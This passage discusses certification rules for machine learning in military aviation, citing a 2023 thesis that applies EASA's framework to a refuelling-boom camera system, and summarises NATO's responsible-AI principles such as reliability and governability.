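Military authorities can borrow the civil methods, but they can't assume that the same limits will suit a fighter. In a 2023 thesis, Capdevila Llompart found that work on rules for machine learning lagged in military aviation, and proposed a NATO standardisation agreement to fill the gap. The thesis applies EASA's framework to a camera system that guides a tanker's refuelling boom to another aircraft. It also identifies needs with no close civil equivalent, such as identifying targets, evading threats and integrating weapons.

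NATO's Principles of Responsible Use for AI, which give some indication of what its members want, include explainability and traceability, reliability, and "governability". Governability covers the ability to detect unintended behaviour and disengage a system. Determinism is not one of the principles, and a frozen network that always misidentified the same target would be deterministic but fail the reliability principle.
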